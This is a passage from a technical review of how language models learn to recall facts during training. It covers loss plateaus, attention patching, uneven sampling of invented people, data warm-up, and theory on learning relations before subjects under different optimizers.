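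Copies made later in training learned the new sequences better, most clearly in the larger models. Since the sequences were new, the frozen attention could not have contained anything specific to them. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to use the attention layer's output to tell 1,000 unseen sequences apart. It was more than 80% accurate from early in training, and copies learned better when the classifier was more accurate. Many of the heads attended to fixed positions, which provides useful information about any sequence.

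This is good evidence that attention trained on some items can help a model store others. But each copy also inherited the original model's feed-forward layers. Perhaps those layers had become quicker to train, and the attention contributed little. Nguyen and colleagues partly addressed this with models whose attention weights they held at zero throughout. Copies of these models improved little or not at all, however long the original had trained. However, the originals had also failed to memorise their own sequences, so their feed-forward layers were a poor substitute for successfully trained ones.

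In another test, they replaced all the sequences halfway through training. The final model had forgotten the first set. When they combined its attention with the feed-forward layers saved just before the change, the combined model recalled the first set better than chance. This suggests that the memorised sequences were stored mostly in the feed-forward layers, although the attention had also trained on the first set before the change. The task has no relations and no differently worded statements of the same fact, so these results concern memorisation rather than the kind of knowledge tested with the biographies.

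### What causes the plateau

Zucchet and colleagues had suggested two causes for the plateau, a saddle point and the need for several biographies of each person. Attention patching adds missing routing as a third cause.

The effect of population size lends some support to the idea that the model needs repeated biographies. But long before the plateau ends, the training text contains enough evidence to show that the answers depend on the person. By step 500 the model has trained on 64,000 biographies, one per person on average. Because the program picks people at random, about 17,000 of them have appeared at least twice, each time with the same six answers.

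The model can't make that comparison, because it retains nothing of an earlier biography except the small changes that biography made to the parameters. Repetition can help only if training has left some trace of Zhu's first biography and the model can use it when Zhu appears again. Attention patching affects whether these conditions are met. The second model sees each person no more often than an ordinary model does, yet with good patterns it has no plateau. So a lack of repetition can't account for the plateau on its own. It may still explain why routing takes so long to form, because the benefit of attending to a name appears only as names recur. The reference model had already formed its routing when it supplied its patterns.

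Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a small transformer to read 16 random numbers and output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. Every training step used new random sequences, so the model had to learn a rule and had no facts to memorise. It still went through a plateau, during which it got the first number right and most of the sums wrong.

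In this task the best attention pattern is known. To compute each sum, the model should attend only to the two numbers involved. Gopalani and Hu found that the share of attention on the correct positions rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, and had already grown considerably before the loss dropped. Multiplying the attention on those positions by 10 from the start of training made the model learn faster, while multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made the plateau last much longer.

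They then trained new models with some parts fixed at their final values from an earlier run. Fixing the token vectors and the weights that determine the attention pattern removed the plateau. Fixing the feed-forward layer did not, and neither did fixing the token vectors and output layer without the attention weights. This result is easier to interpret than the one for biographies because the correct attention pattern depends only on position, so it can't carry information about a particular sequence. It shows that slow learning of attention can produce a plateau by itself, but not that this happens when a model also has to store thousands of facts.

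The saddle-point explanation is harder to test with these experiments. A saddle point would produce a long flat stretch followed by progress, and it would also fit with the plateau disappearing when a model no longer has to learn its attention. But other causes of slow learning could produce the same curve, and Zucchet and colleagues report no measurements of the gradient or the shape of the loss around the plateau.

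All three explanations can be true, because they describe different aspects of the same delay. The model may lack routing, which would leave only a weak error signal at the name. The weak signal would keep the parameters near a saddle point, and the frequency with which names recur would affect how quickly the parameters leave it. An account limited to attention would be too narrow, because the recurrent Hawk model also has a plateau.

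For biographies, the reverse of attention patching would help separate routing from storage. Researchers could give a new model the trained token vectors and feed-forward layers of a reference model, which contain many of the facts, and train its attention from scratch. If missing routing is the main cause of the plateau, the new model should still stall. If it started recalling the facts almost at once, the slow part would be learning representations that attention can use.

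## How often each person appears and which people come first

In the biography experiments so far, every invented person was equally likely to appear. In real text, a few people appear constantly and most appear rarely. Zucchet and colleagues reasoned that if the routing a model builds for some people also works for others, the model could build it from a small group and then use it for everyone. Since the plateau is shorter with fewer people, it should also end sooner when a few people dominate the text. They tested this by changing how often each person appears, and then which people appear first. The results also help answer whether the routing works for people the model hasn't learned about yet, a question that attention patching left partly open.

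### Sampling some people more often than others

To make the frequencies uneven, the researchers numbered the people from 1 to N and had the program pick person i with probability

p(i) = i^(−α) / Σ j^(−α)

where the sum runs over everyone, so that the probabilities add up to one. With α = 0, everyone is equally likely to appear. With α = 1, the second person appears half as often as the first and the third a third as often, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Values in between give milder differences. The team tried α = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 with populations of 4,000 to 256,000 people. In the test, every person still counted equally, however often they had appeared in training.

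For a population of 64,000, a run of 16,000 steps contains 2,048,000 biographies. The formula divides them as follows, with α = 0.7 as an example of a moderately uneven distribution.

| | α = 0 | α = 0.7 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies of the 1st person | 32 | 22,900 | 176,000 |
| Biographies of the 1,000th person | 32 | 182 | 176 |
| Biographies of the 32,000th person | 32 | 16 | 5.5 |
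| Biographies of the 64,000th person | 32 | 10 | 2.7 |
| Share of the text about the first 1,000 people | 1.6% | 27% | 64% |

The 1,000th person appears about equally often at α = 0.7 and α = 1. Raising α from 0.7 to 1 mainly shifts biographies from people at the bottom of the list to a handful at the top. At α = 1, the first ten people account for a quarter of the text, and a typical batch of 128 biographies contains 11 about the first person.

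In runs of 16,000 steps, the plateau became much shorter as α increased, was shortest for α between 0.6 and 0.8 at every population size, and grew longer again at higher values. Larger populations still had longer plateaus than smaller ones. The team tested α at intervals of 0.2, so the results locate the best value only roughly.

Zucchet and colleagues think that high values of α hurt because the model overfits to the most frequent people, learning things about them that don't carry over to anyone else. The uneven text may also skew the model's estimate of how common each answer is. At α = 1, the first person's birthplace makes up at least 8.6% of the birthplaces in the training text, although only about one person in 800 was born there. A model that has learned only how common each answer is in its training text would therefore give that city too much probability for nearly everyone in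 the test.

The shorter plateau suggests that rare people benefit from routing built on frequent ones. The 1,000 most frequent people make up only 1.6% of the test, so even perfect recall of their facts would lower the average attribute loss only from about 6.8 to 6.7. But at α = 0.7, about 12,000 people, who make up 19% of the test, appear more often than they would with equal sampling. The loss could start falling early because the model learns about these people sooner, while it still knows nothing about the rest.

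### The cost for rare people

Once the plateau has ended, uneven sampling becomes a disadvantage. Everyone has six facts and counts equally in the test, so the average loss over the population eventually depends on the people the model sees least often, whom it learns most slowly. In the table, the last person gets 32 biographies with equal sampling, 10 at α = 0.7 and fewer than three at α = 1. With equal sampling, the plateau alone lasted about seven biographies per person.

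How often the most common people appear therefore largely determines how long the plateau lasts, and how often the rarest appear determines how quickly total knowledge grows afterwards. Zucchet and colleagues predicted from this that the best distribution would be more uneven when the plateau takes up more of the training run, either because there are more people or the run is shorter.

Some arithmetic with their formula for plateau length shows why. With 64,000 people and equal sampling, the plateau takes about 3,400 of 16,000 steps and leaves 12,600 for learning facts. If uneven sampling halved the plateau, the model would have about 13% more steps for learning facts. With 256,000 people, the plateau takes about 10,300 steps and leaves only 5,700, so halving it would add about 90%. The larger gain is more likely to make up for showing the rarest people a third as often.

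As predicted, the α with the lowest final loss increased with the number of people and decreased with the number of training steps. The α that gives the shortest plateau, by contrast, stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 for every population. When people appeared infrequently, the best uneven distribution also gave a model that knew considerably more at the end of training than one trained with equal sampling. The search included equal sampling (α = 0), so the best α could never do worse, which makes its change in the predicted direction the more informative finding.

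*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by varying model size. With power-law data, the loss fell steadily as models grew. With uniform data, it stayed nearly flat until the model reached a critical size, then dropped sharply. The paper suggests that power-law data helps because a model can learn facts in order of frequency, while in uniform data no fact stands out to be learned first. This explanation doesn't involve routing, and it could also apply to the biographies.

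How much less a model learns about people who appear rarely also depends on the training method. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) compares optimizers on questions about invented people, where the number of questions per person follows a power law. Models trained with Muon, a newer optimizer, learned rare associations better than those trained with Adam. Zucchet's team used AdamW, a variant of Adam, so with another optimizer uneven sampling might have done less harm and the best α might have been different. Arithmetic precision matters too. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) groups invented people by how many of their biographies a model is trained on, and reports that training with four-bit numbers, which saves computing power, slows the learning of rare facts.

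### A small group of celebrities

A power law gives nearly everyone a different frequency. Zucchet and colleagues also tried a simpler variant with only two frequencies, a higher one for a group of "celebrities" and a lower one for everyone else. They tried groups of 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 celebrities, and made each celebrity 2, 4, 8 or 16 times as likely to appear as a non-celebrity.

For example, if 4,000 of 64,000 people are celebrities with a weight of 8, a run of 16,000 steps contains about 178 biographies of each celebrity and 22 of everyone else. The best celebrity distributions were about as good as the best power laws. So the exact shape of the distribution seems to matter less than having a moderately large group of people who appear often, and the benefit doesn't require one or two people to dominate the text.

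The model still learns facts about rarely seen people more slowly. In a run with 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom were celebrities with a weight of 8, the model reliably recalled the celebrities' facts after 16,000 steps but only about half of everyone else's. By then it had trained on about 89 biographies of each celebrity and 11 of each non-celebrity.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li had already found a benefit from celebrities, using a different design. They created two groups of 100,000 people each. Every celebrity had five biographies, which varied in wording and in the order of the facts, while everyone in the "minority" group had only one. They trained a model on both groups, fine-tuned it on questions about the celebrities and then asked it about the minority. It answered 86.8% of these questions correctly, compared with 4.4% when the training text contained no celebrities.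 With more natural biographies written by the language model Llama, adding celebrities raised accuracy from 10.0% to 76.3%.

The minority's biographies and the way the model was trained on them hadn't changed, and the fine-tuning contained no questions about the minority. Using classifiers, Allen-Zhu and Li also found that with celebrities in the training text, the model linked the minority's facts more directly to their names. When they replaced the celebrities' biographies with text from Wikipedia and books, the model's English improved but it still couldn't answer questions about the minority. So the benefit came from training on other biographies in a similar form.

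The two celebrity results measure different things. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, the celebrities have more varied biographies than the minority, which seems to teach the model to rely on the name rather than on earlier facts in the text. In the newer experiment, everyone gets freshly worded biographies and the celebrities differ only in appearing more often, so the benefit is mostly speed. Zucchet and colleagues regard their result as a partial explanation of the earlier one, and suggest that the benefit was larger there because each minority biography had only one version. Both results fit the idea that a model can learn from one group how to recall facts and use this for another group.

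### Starting with a small group

The cost for rare people comes from keeping the same distribution throughout training. An uneven distribution is most useful before the plateau ends and an even one afterwards, so Zucchet and colleagues tried switching between the two. In their data warm-up, the model first trains on a small group of people and then on the whole population, which includes the first group. Within each stage, everyone is equally likely to appear. (Learning-rate warm-up, a common technique that starts training with small parameter changes, is unrelated, and these runs did not use it.)

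Data warm-up trains the model on biographies of fewer people at first. This resembles curriculum learning, in which a model trains on easy examples before hard ones, except that the early biographies are no easier than the later ones.

The researchers tried warm-up groups of 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 people, and warm-ups lasting 1, 2, 4 or 8 epochs. They defined an epoch as the number of steps in which the model reads as many biographies as there are people in the whole population. With 128,000 people and batches of 128 biographies, an epoch is 1,000 steps.

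The formula for plateau length gives a plateau of about 5,900 steps when the model trains on 128,000 people from the start, and about 1,900 steps with 32,000. A warm-up of 2,000 steps on 32,000 people could therefore end the plateau 3,900 steps sooner, saving almost a quarter of a 16,000-step run. This is only an estimate, because the formula comes from runs with a fixed population. The estimate also assumes that the model doesn't stall again when the other 96,000 people are added.

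Warm-up worked better than both equal sampling and the best fixed uneven distribution. The gains were largest when there were so many people that a model trained with equal sampling had only begun to learn facts by the end of training.

The search was coarse because the distribution could change only after a whole number of the specified epochs, which are longer for larger populations. With 256,000 people, the shortest warm-up lasted 2,000 steps and the longest lasted an entire 16,000-step run. The team suggests that adding people gradually or ending the warm-up when the plateau ends might work better.

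#### Could the model just be learning fewer people?

The best settings were inside the range searched for 64,000 people and 8,000 steps, but at its edge for 128,000 people and 16,000 steps, which suggested that a longer warm-up on more people would have been better. This raised a doubt about the explanation, because if the best warm-up is long and uses a large group, the model may do well because it spends most of its time learning a smaller number of people thoroughly. The second stage might then contribute little.

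Zucchet and colleagues also trained a model with no warm-up on only 83,000 of the 128,000 people, each appearing equally often. Its accuracy on those 83,000 was 97.72%, but it could recall nothing about the other 45,000, so its accuracy over all 128,000 would be 63.26%. The model with warm-up reached 94.92% over all 128,000.

The control shows that a model can't match warm-up simply by concentrating on fewer people. The choice of 83,000 isn't critical. Apart from a few correct guesses, a model can answer correctly only about people it has learned, so it would have to learn about 95% of the population to reach 94.92% overall. Concentrating on a group that large would barely reduce the population size, so there would be little to gain from a shorter plateau.

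The accuracy with warm-up also shows that the model learned most of the facts about people left out of the first stage. The largest warm-up group in the search was 32,000 people, a quarter of the population. Even if the model recalled every fact about this group, it must have recalled at least 93% of the facts about the other 96,000 people to reach 94.92% overall. It had trained on an average of at most 15 biographies for each of them, because even the shortest warm-up took 1,000 steps. The control run used about 25 biographies per person.

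This is stronger evidence for reuse than the shorter plateau with uneven sampling. The model learns something from the first group that helps it learn facts about other people, and that something can't be the facts themselves, because each person's facts are independent of everyone else's.

The control doesn't show what the reusable part is. The attention patching results make routing a good candidate, but during warm-up the model also learns the sentence templates, the vectors for common answers and the general scale of its parameters. Patching a warmed-up model's attention patterns into a new model would help separate these. Warming up on people who never appear again would also be useful. If reusable routing is what matters, this should work about as well as warming up on people who stay in the population. Zucchet and colleagues suggest using synthetic data early in training, because a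 model doesn't retain the facts in text it reads before the plateau ends.

The comparison also slightly favours warm-up, because it sets the best of 20 warm-up settings, each run once, against a single equal-sampling setting. The best of many runs will tend to look better even if the settings differ only by chance. The earlier equal-sampling runs varied very little between seeds, so chance is unlikely to explain a large gain, but it could affect which warm-up setting looked best. The researchers did not set out to optimise warm-up, and their results are better evidence that it can help than of how long it should last.

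### Repetition in arithmetic

Earlier work had found that repetition could shorten plateaus in tasks that don't involve recalling facts. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained transformers on arithmetic problems, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. They kept the total number of training examples fixed and varied how many were distinct.

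Models learned more when they saw a smaller set of examples repeatedly, unless the set was too small. Each model trained on a billion examples in total, counting repeats. One that saw 25 million different examples about 42 times each learned to predict 62 of the first 100 divisors, while one that rarely saw the same example twice learned 27. A model with only one million different examples overfitted and stopped at 21.

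Charton and Kempe then tried to combine the benefits of repetition and variety. In what they called two-set training, they showed the model a small random set of examples much more often than the rest. With 600 million training examples, including repeats, drawn from 100 million different ones, ordinary training produced 27 correct divisors. When a random 50,000 examples made up a quarter of the training data, the number rose to 69. Each of those 50,000 appeared about 3,000 times, and each of the others appeared between four and five times.

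Multiplication modulo 67 gave a more extreme result. Under the same totals, none of 30 models reached 50% accuracy with ordinary training. With two-set training, 88% of models reached 50%, and just over half reached 99%. The learning curves for this task had long plateaus between sudden improvements.

The design is similar to the celebrity experiment, with a frequent group and a rare one, and some details also agree. Smooth distributions of frequency also worked for the divisor problem. An intermediate degree of unevenness worked best, giving 65 correct divisors, compared with 19 and 56 at the two ends of the range. Choosing the repeated examples deliberately, for instance by favouring small numbers, made little difference or hurt performance. Replacing the repeated examples with new ones during training did not affect performance, which suggests that the model learned something general from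 them and did not depend on the particular examples used.

Arithmetic still differs from the biography task because it has a rule that a model can apply to numbers it has never seen. Facts about one invented person don't reveal where another was born, so only the method of recall can carry over from person to person. The arithmetic models also saw exactly the same examples again, while the biography models saw the same people in newly written biographies.

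In Charton and Kempe's experiments, two-set training worked only when each batch mixed repeated and other examples. The models failed to learn when each batch came entirely from one set. This seems to conflict with data warm-up, which helps even though it keeps the small group separate for thousands of steps. The schedule may explain the difference, because Charton and Kempe switched between the two kinds of batches throughout training, while warm-up switches only once, to a population that includes the first group.

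Zucchet and colleagues cite a study of a third kind of task, in which Park and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from a mixture of random processes called Markov chains. Using fewer different processes also shortened the plateau, but the models generalised less well to unfamiliar data. *Facts in Stats* likewise notes that low diversity can impair generalisation. Data warm-up avoids some of this problem by bringing back the full population before training ends.

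### Another explanation for faster learning

Newer work on algorithmic tasks supports starting with a small dataset, but raises doubts about why it helps. *Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares small and large datasets on several tasks, including sparse parity. In one version, the input is a list of 20 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the model has to learn which six of them are multiplied to give the answer.

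A small network learned the task in 1,500 steps with a dataset of 16,384 examples, but needed more than 2,000 steps with all 1,048,576 possible inputs. Each step used the entire dataset, so training on the smaller one took nearly 100 times less computation. Both runs used each of their examples once per step, so extra repetition of individual examples can't explain the difference.

Liu and colleagues attribute it to chance patterns in small datasets. In a random sample, some inputs appear with one answer slightly more often than the other by chance, and the smaller the sample, the stronger these biases are. These biases make the network's later layer grow faster, and a larger later layer sends a stronger error signal back to the earlier layer, which has to learn which inputs matter.

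Two results support this explanation. Training on a small dataset with random labels, which contain no information about the task, sped up learning by about as much as training with the correct labels. Adjusting the initial size or learning rate of individual layers also made the advantage of small datasets much smaller.

They also found that starting with a small dataset and expanding it worked for several tasks, including addition modulo a prime number. It made little difference whether the later datasets contained the earlier examples. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) found a similar schedule effective for noisy parity problems, with transformers training on a tenth of the data for the first part of the run and on all of it for the rest.

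A similar effect could contribute to the benefit of data warm-up. With a small group of people, chance associations between names and answers are stronger, which might make certain layers grow before the model builds any useful routing. The larger layers would then speed up learning for everyone. Attention patching provides separate evidence that routing matters, so both explanations may be partly right. If layer growth is the main cause, a model trained on everyone from the start should get most of the benefit of warm-up if each layer's learning rate is tuned. Zucchet and colleagues used one learning rate for the whole model, so their results don't settle this.

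### Tests on facts and ordinary text

The evidence on how well these findings carry over to larger models is mixed, partly because studies use the word "diversity" for different things. Data warm-up reduces the number of people while keeping their biographies varied, whereas repeating the same documents also reduces the variety of wording that models need to recall facts flexibly.

*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) tests the second kind of repetition by continuing to train existing language models on new knowledge. Repetition helped, and paraphrasing the documents helped further, though less with larger batches. With the total amount of text held fixed, replacing some of the repeated documents with texts that presented the knowledge from other angles improved both understanding and factual recall. So when a model will read about a subject many times, it learns more from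 varied texts than from the same amount of exact copies. This is evidence against repeating a small set of documents, but not against data warm-up, which also uses varied texts.

Ordinary text gives less reason to favour repetition. *Beyond Repetition* (2025) cites a finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that repeating text up to four times worked about as well as using new text, but further repetition brought no benefit. Charton and Kempe cite a 2022 study by Hernandez and colleagues in which repeating part of the training data made language models worse. Both findings concern how well a model predicts text in general. A model could get better at recalling facts about particular people without much change in that measure, because the words that state those facts make up a small part of ordinary text.

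Other experiments place biographies among ordinary web text, which is closer to how large models learn. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) does this with models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the largest of which is far larger than Zucchet's default model. In a typical run, biographies of 320,000 people made up a tenth of 32 billion tokens. The model went through the biographies about 100 times, and through the much larger web dataset less than once. Changing the mixture can abruptly change how much a model learns, so the data distribution also matters for larger models and more realistic text. But the study varies the share of biographies in the mixture rather than the number of people over time, as data warm-up does.

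Curriculum learning has had some success at larger scale. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tests a curriculum as a warm-up stage before ordinary training, with up to 100 billion tokens of text. The warm-up gave an improvement of about 3.1%, and the model stayed ahead of the baseline at every checkpoint. This result shows that the order of training data can matter in realistic training. However, because the curriculum ordered text by measures of difficulty, the result does not show that starting with fewer people or places helps a model build its recall circuit.

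In his November 2025 talk, Zucchet still listed as an open question whether the benefits of reduced diversity carry over to more realistic settings. His team had suggested in an earlier presentation that large language models might learn factual recall faster because internet text is so uneven. In the November talk, he also asked whether natural language is already close to the best distribution for learning factual recall. If it is, adding a warm-up stage might bring little improvement.

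We can't answer that question directly from the biography results. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that recall in large language models improves with model size and with how often a topic appears. It describes the frequencies of concepts in natural language as a power law with an exponent above 1, which is more uneven than the exponents of 0.6 to 0.8 that gave the shortest plateau in the biography experiments. But the best exponent for final knowledge increased with population size, and natural text covers far more than 256,000 subjects. We also can't tell from a subject's frequency how often natural text states a particular fact about it.

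## A model that learns the relation before the subject

The models in the biography experiments have millions of parameters, so nobody can work out on paper how their training will go. Nichani and colleagues also analyse the training of a far smaller model on a simpler task, in the same paper as their storage results. This model, too, goes through a stage in which it ignores the subject and gives a plausible answer for the relation. Because the model is simple, they could prove when this happens.

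### A fact hidden among noise

The task has S subjects and R relations, and each subject-relation pair has one correct answer. Each training sequence contains the two tokens of one pair at random positions, random noise tokens in the other positions, and an end marker, where the model has to predict the answer. For example, a sequence might have "France" in second place and "capital" in fifth, with noise around them, and the answer would be "Paris". The model has to pick out the two useful tokens and store the answer for every pair.

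No answer belongs to more than one relation, so nothing can be both a capital and a president. D is the largest number of different answers that any relation has.

The model is a single attention head with no feed-forward layer. It also computes attention without the softmax, a simplification known as linear attention. The token vectors are fixed and at right angles to each other, so there is no interference between stored associations. The model scores each answer a as

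score(a) = Σ k(z) · v(a, z)

where the sum runs over the tokens z in the sequence. Here k(z) is the attention that the end marker pays to token z, and v(a, z) is how strongly that token promotes the answer a. A softmax at the output turns the scores into probabilities.

In a trained model, "France" promotes both Paris and the French president, while "capital" promotes every capital. Paris scores highest because both words promote it and their effects add up. Chughtai and colleagues found this kind of addition in Pythia.

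### Why the relation comes first

Every sequence contains one of S subjects and one of R relations, so each subject appears in one sequence out of S and each relation in one out of R. If there are more subjects than relations, each relation appears more often than each subject. For example, 64 subjects and 16 relations make 1,024 pairs. If each pair appears once, each relation appears 64 times and each subject 16 times.

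The difference matters because of how the weights grow. Nichani and colleagues study gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent that takes infinitely small steps and uses the exact average loss over all possible sequences. The weights then change at the rates

dv(a, z)/dt = k(z) · g(a, z)

dk(z)/dt = Σ v(a, z) · g(a, z)

where the sum runs over the answers. The term g(a, z) measures how much the model underestimates answer a when token z is present. It is an average over all sequences, and those without z contribute nothing, so it is small for rare tokens.

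Each rate contains the other weight as a factor, so attention and associations strengthen each other. If both weights start near zero, they grow exponentially, with a lower growth rate for rare tokens.

Suppose all weights start at about 10⁻⁸ and the relation weights grow at twice the rate of the subject weights. By the time the relation weights have grown by a factor of 10⁸, to about 1, the subject weights have grown by a factor of only 10⁴, to about 10⁻⁴. The score depends on the product of k and v, which is then about 1 for the relation and 10⁻⁸ for the subject, so the model's predictions depend almost entirely on the relation.

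The theorem makes this argument precise. It assumes that every pair is equally likely, that the weights start very small and in fixed proportions, and that

S ≥ 8R√(2D)

There must also be at least 4R√(2D)·T different noise tokens, where T is the length of the sequence, so that each one is rare. Under these conditions, the model's probabilities at some point in training are as close as we like to the actual frequencies of the relation's answers, whatever the subject. Up to that point, no subject or noise weight exceeds the square root of the starting scale. In the example, the starting scale is 10⁻⁸, so the limit is 10⁻⁴.

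A companion theorem shows that the loss later falls arbitrarily close to zero, so the model does eventually learn the subjects. The proof uses a quantity, k(z)² − Σ v(a, z)², that stays constant during training. The starting weights make it positive, so k(z) can never reach zero and the model can't get stuck ignoring a useful token.

Nichani and colleagues call the intermediate period a hallucination stage, because a model asked for the capital of France would name a random country's capital. "Relation-only stage" is a more neutral name.

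They also trained the model with 16 subjects, four relations and eight answers per relation, starting every weight at 0.00001. The loss began near ln 32, or 3.47, as expected from guessing among all 32 answers. It then levelled off near ln 8, or 2.08, when the model had learned which eight answers fitted the relation but not which one fitted the subject. Finally, the loss fell to zero.

With these numbers of relations and answers, the theorem requires at least 128 subjects, so its condition is stricter than necessary. An attention head with the usual softmax and random token vectors went through the same stages, although the proof doesn't cover it. But the intermediate stage may look different when subjects don't greatly outnumber relations.

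### How far the subject lags behind

The theorem shows that the model learns the relation first, but not how much longer the subject takes. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) calculates this difference. It uses the same kind of sequence and the same linear attention, but gives every subject-relation pair its own answer, so S subjects and R relations have S × R answers. All subjects are equally common, as are all relations, and the weights for both start at the same size. Any difference in learning time must therefore come from S, R or the optimizer.

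Because the data treat all subjects alike and all relations alike, four numbers are enough to determine the model's predictions. They are the attention paid to subjects (β_S), the strength of the subjects' associations (α_S), and the same two quantities for relations (β_R and α_R). The probability of the correct answer is the product of two factors:

subject factor = 1 / (1 + (S − 1) · e^(−α_S·β_S/√R))

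relation factor = 1 / (1 + (R − 1) · e^(−α_R·β_R/√S))

With 64 subjects and 16 relations, an untrained model gives the correct answer a probability of about 1/64 × 1/16, or 1/1,024. Once it has learned the relation but not the subject, the second factor is close to 1 and the probability is about 1/64. Li and colleagues define each factor's learning time as the time it takes to reach a chosen level, such as 90%.

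Under gradient flow, the subject's learning time divided by the relation's grows as

√(S/R)

if we leave out logarithmic factors. The ratio might seem as if it should be S/R, because the model sees each relation S/R times as often as each subject. But a relation is compatible with S different answers and a subject with only R, so the learning signal from a relation is spread more thinly. When a signal is spread evenly over n answers, its overall strength (the length of the vector) is proportional to 1/√n. The early growth rate is therefore about 1/(R√S) for relations and 1/(S√R) for subjects, and dividing the first by the second gives √(S/R).

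For S = 64 and R = 16, the ratio is √4, or 2. The model sees each relation four times as often as each subject, but the weaker signal reduces that advantage to a factor of two. Li and colleagues solved the equations numerically for this case and found a ratio of about 2. With a target of 90%, the ratio also followed the square-root rule closely as they varied S and R between 4 and 1,024. The rule still held when they trained the attention model itself with stochastic gradient descent, using batches of 128 sequences and different starting weights.

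#### Applying the formula to 64,000 people

The default biography dataset has 64,000 people and six relations. The formula gives √(64,000/6), or about 103, so the model would take about 100 times as long to learn the subject as the relation. This figure illustrates how wide the gap can become, but it isn't a prediction for the biography experiment.

One reason is that the logarithmic factors matter at this size. If the weights don't start very small and the target accuracy is moderate, the fuller version of the formula gives about 62. That figure still leaves out constant factors that the theory doesn't determine.

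The biographies also violate the assumption that every pair has its own answer. The 64,000 people have only 800 birthplaces, so about 80 people share each one. The signal from the birthplace relation is spread over 800 answers instead of 64,000, which makes it about nine times as strong. With the same rough growth rates, relations with this many answers would grow about 900 times as fast as subjects. The formula's estimate could therefore be far too low for the biographies even if the rest of the theory applied to them.

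Other assumptions also fail. No single token of a name identifies a person. Words such as "was born in" make up much of a biography and indicate the relation, so they are not noise. Zucchet and colleagues also trained with AdamW, and the optimizer affects the ratio.

### How the optimizer changes the order

Gradient descent makes larger changes where the gradient is larger, so in this task it updates the relation's associations more strongly than the subject's. Muon is designed to even out such differences. It breaks the update of a weight matrix into directions, each with a strength (its singular value), and gives them all the same strength, replacing UΣVᵀ with UVᵀ.

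Li and colleagues analyse an idealised Muon with infinitely small steps and no momentum. The subject and relation associations then grow at exactly the same speed, and the ratio of learning times stays constant apart from a logarithmic factor, instead of growing as a power of S/R. This factor is about 1.2 for 64 subjects and 16 relations, and only about 2.6 even for 64,000 subjects and six relations.

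Training with Muon also slows down less at high accuracy. Under gradient flow, the error signal shrinks as the model's answers improve, so halving an already small error roughly doubles the training time. With the idealised Muon, training time increases only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy.

More even learning helps in this task because the model needs both the subject and the relation, and it learns the slower one sooner. It isn't always an advantage, though. Li and colleagues cite experiments by Dragutinović and co-workers in which Muon made it harder for a model to discover representations that several tasks could share.

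#### Why Adam depends on the token vectors

Idealised Adam uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and changes all parameters at the same speed. Its result depends on how the token vectors are arranged. The arrangement does not affect the result of gradient flow or idealised Muon, as long as the vectors stay at right angles to each other.

A case with two parameters shows why. Suppose the gradient is 0.9 in a direction that improves the relation and 0.1 in a direction that improves the subject. If each direction corresponds to one parameter, both gradients are positive and the model learns both at the same speed. Suppose instead that each parameter mixes the two directions, with gradients of (0.9 + 0.1)/√2 = 0.71 and (0.9 − 0.1)/√2 = 0.57. Both are still positive, so both parameters move at the same speed, but their effects on the subject cancel. The model moves only in the direction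 that improves the relation.

Li and colleagues compare two ways of building the token vectors. One-hot vectors give each token its own coordinate. Hadamard vectors spread each token over all the coordinates available to its group, with entries of equal size and a different pattern of plus and minus signs for each token. Subjects, relations and answers can each use either kind, which gives eight combinations. In five of them, the model takes about equally long to learn the subject and the relation. It learns the relation first in one combination and the subject first in the other two.

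| Idealised optimizer and token vectors | Subject time ÷ relation time | For S = 64, R = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | √(S/R) | 2 |
| Muon | 1 | 1 |
| Adam, all one-hot | 1 | 1 |
| Adam, Hadamard for subjects and answers | √R | 4 |
| Adam, Hadamard for answers only | √(R/S) | 1/2 |
| Adam, Hadamard for relations and answers | 1/√S | 1/8 |

The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. The last two rows show that a model can learn the subject before the relation even when there are four times as many subjects. But a language model learns its token vectors during training, and they may not resemble either kind, so we can't use the table to predict which order Adam will produce in practice.

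Having more relations than subjects can also reverse the order. Suppose a dataset lists 800 properties for each of eight planets. Under gradient flow, the ratio is √(8/800), or 0.1, so the model learns to identify the planet in a question ten times sooner than the property.

#### A test with invented people

Li and colleagues also trained a Pythia language model with 35 million parameters on questions about 8,192 invented people, with six facts per person, or 49,152 in total. Each relation had four question wordings for training and two others for testing. They counted how often an answer belonged to the wrong relation and how often to the wrong person.

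Errors about the relation were much rarer than errors about the person, whether the model trained with stochastic gradient descent, AdamW or Muon. With gradient descent, errors about the person hardly decreased for the first 10,000 steps. They decreased much earlier with Muon, and AdamW was in between. After 30,000 steps, all three had reached similar accuracy.

The choice of optimizer therefore affected the length of the delay but not the order. This is some evidence that a transformer usually learns the relation first when it learns about many people and a few kinds of information. The frequency argument may not be the whole explanation, because the relation may also be easier to recognise. A question about a birthplace uses the same few phrases for everyone, while a name consists of several tokens that the model has to combine. The order is best seen as a result of the data and the training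 method, since nothing about facts themselves requires it.

### Is this the same as the biography plateau?

In both stages, the model's predictions depend only on the relation and its loss stays at the no-knowledge baseline for its task, so neither predictions nor loss can distinguish the two stages.

The small model also shows how learning can continue while the loss barely changes. Its subject weights grow throughout the relation-only stage, but they are too small to affect the predictions. If all weights were exactly zero, the growth equations would keep them there, even though other weights would give a much lower loss. That point is a saddle point, and the model starts close to it. This makes it more plausible that a saddle point partly explains the biography plateau. But the small model's delay depends on how small the starting weights are, and in the experiment they were 0.00001, so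 we can't use it to estimate how long a normally initialised transformer would stall.

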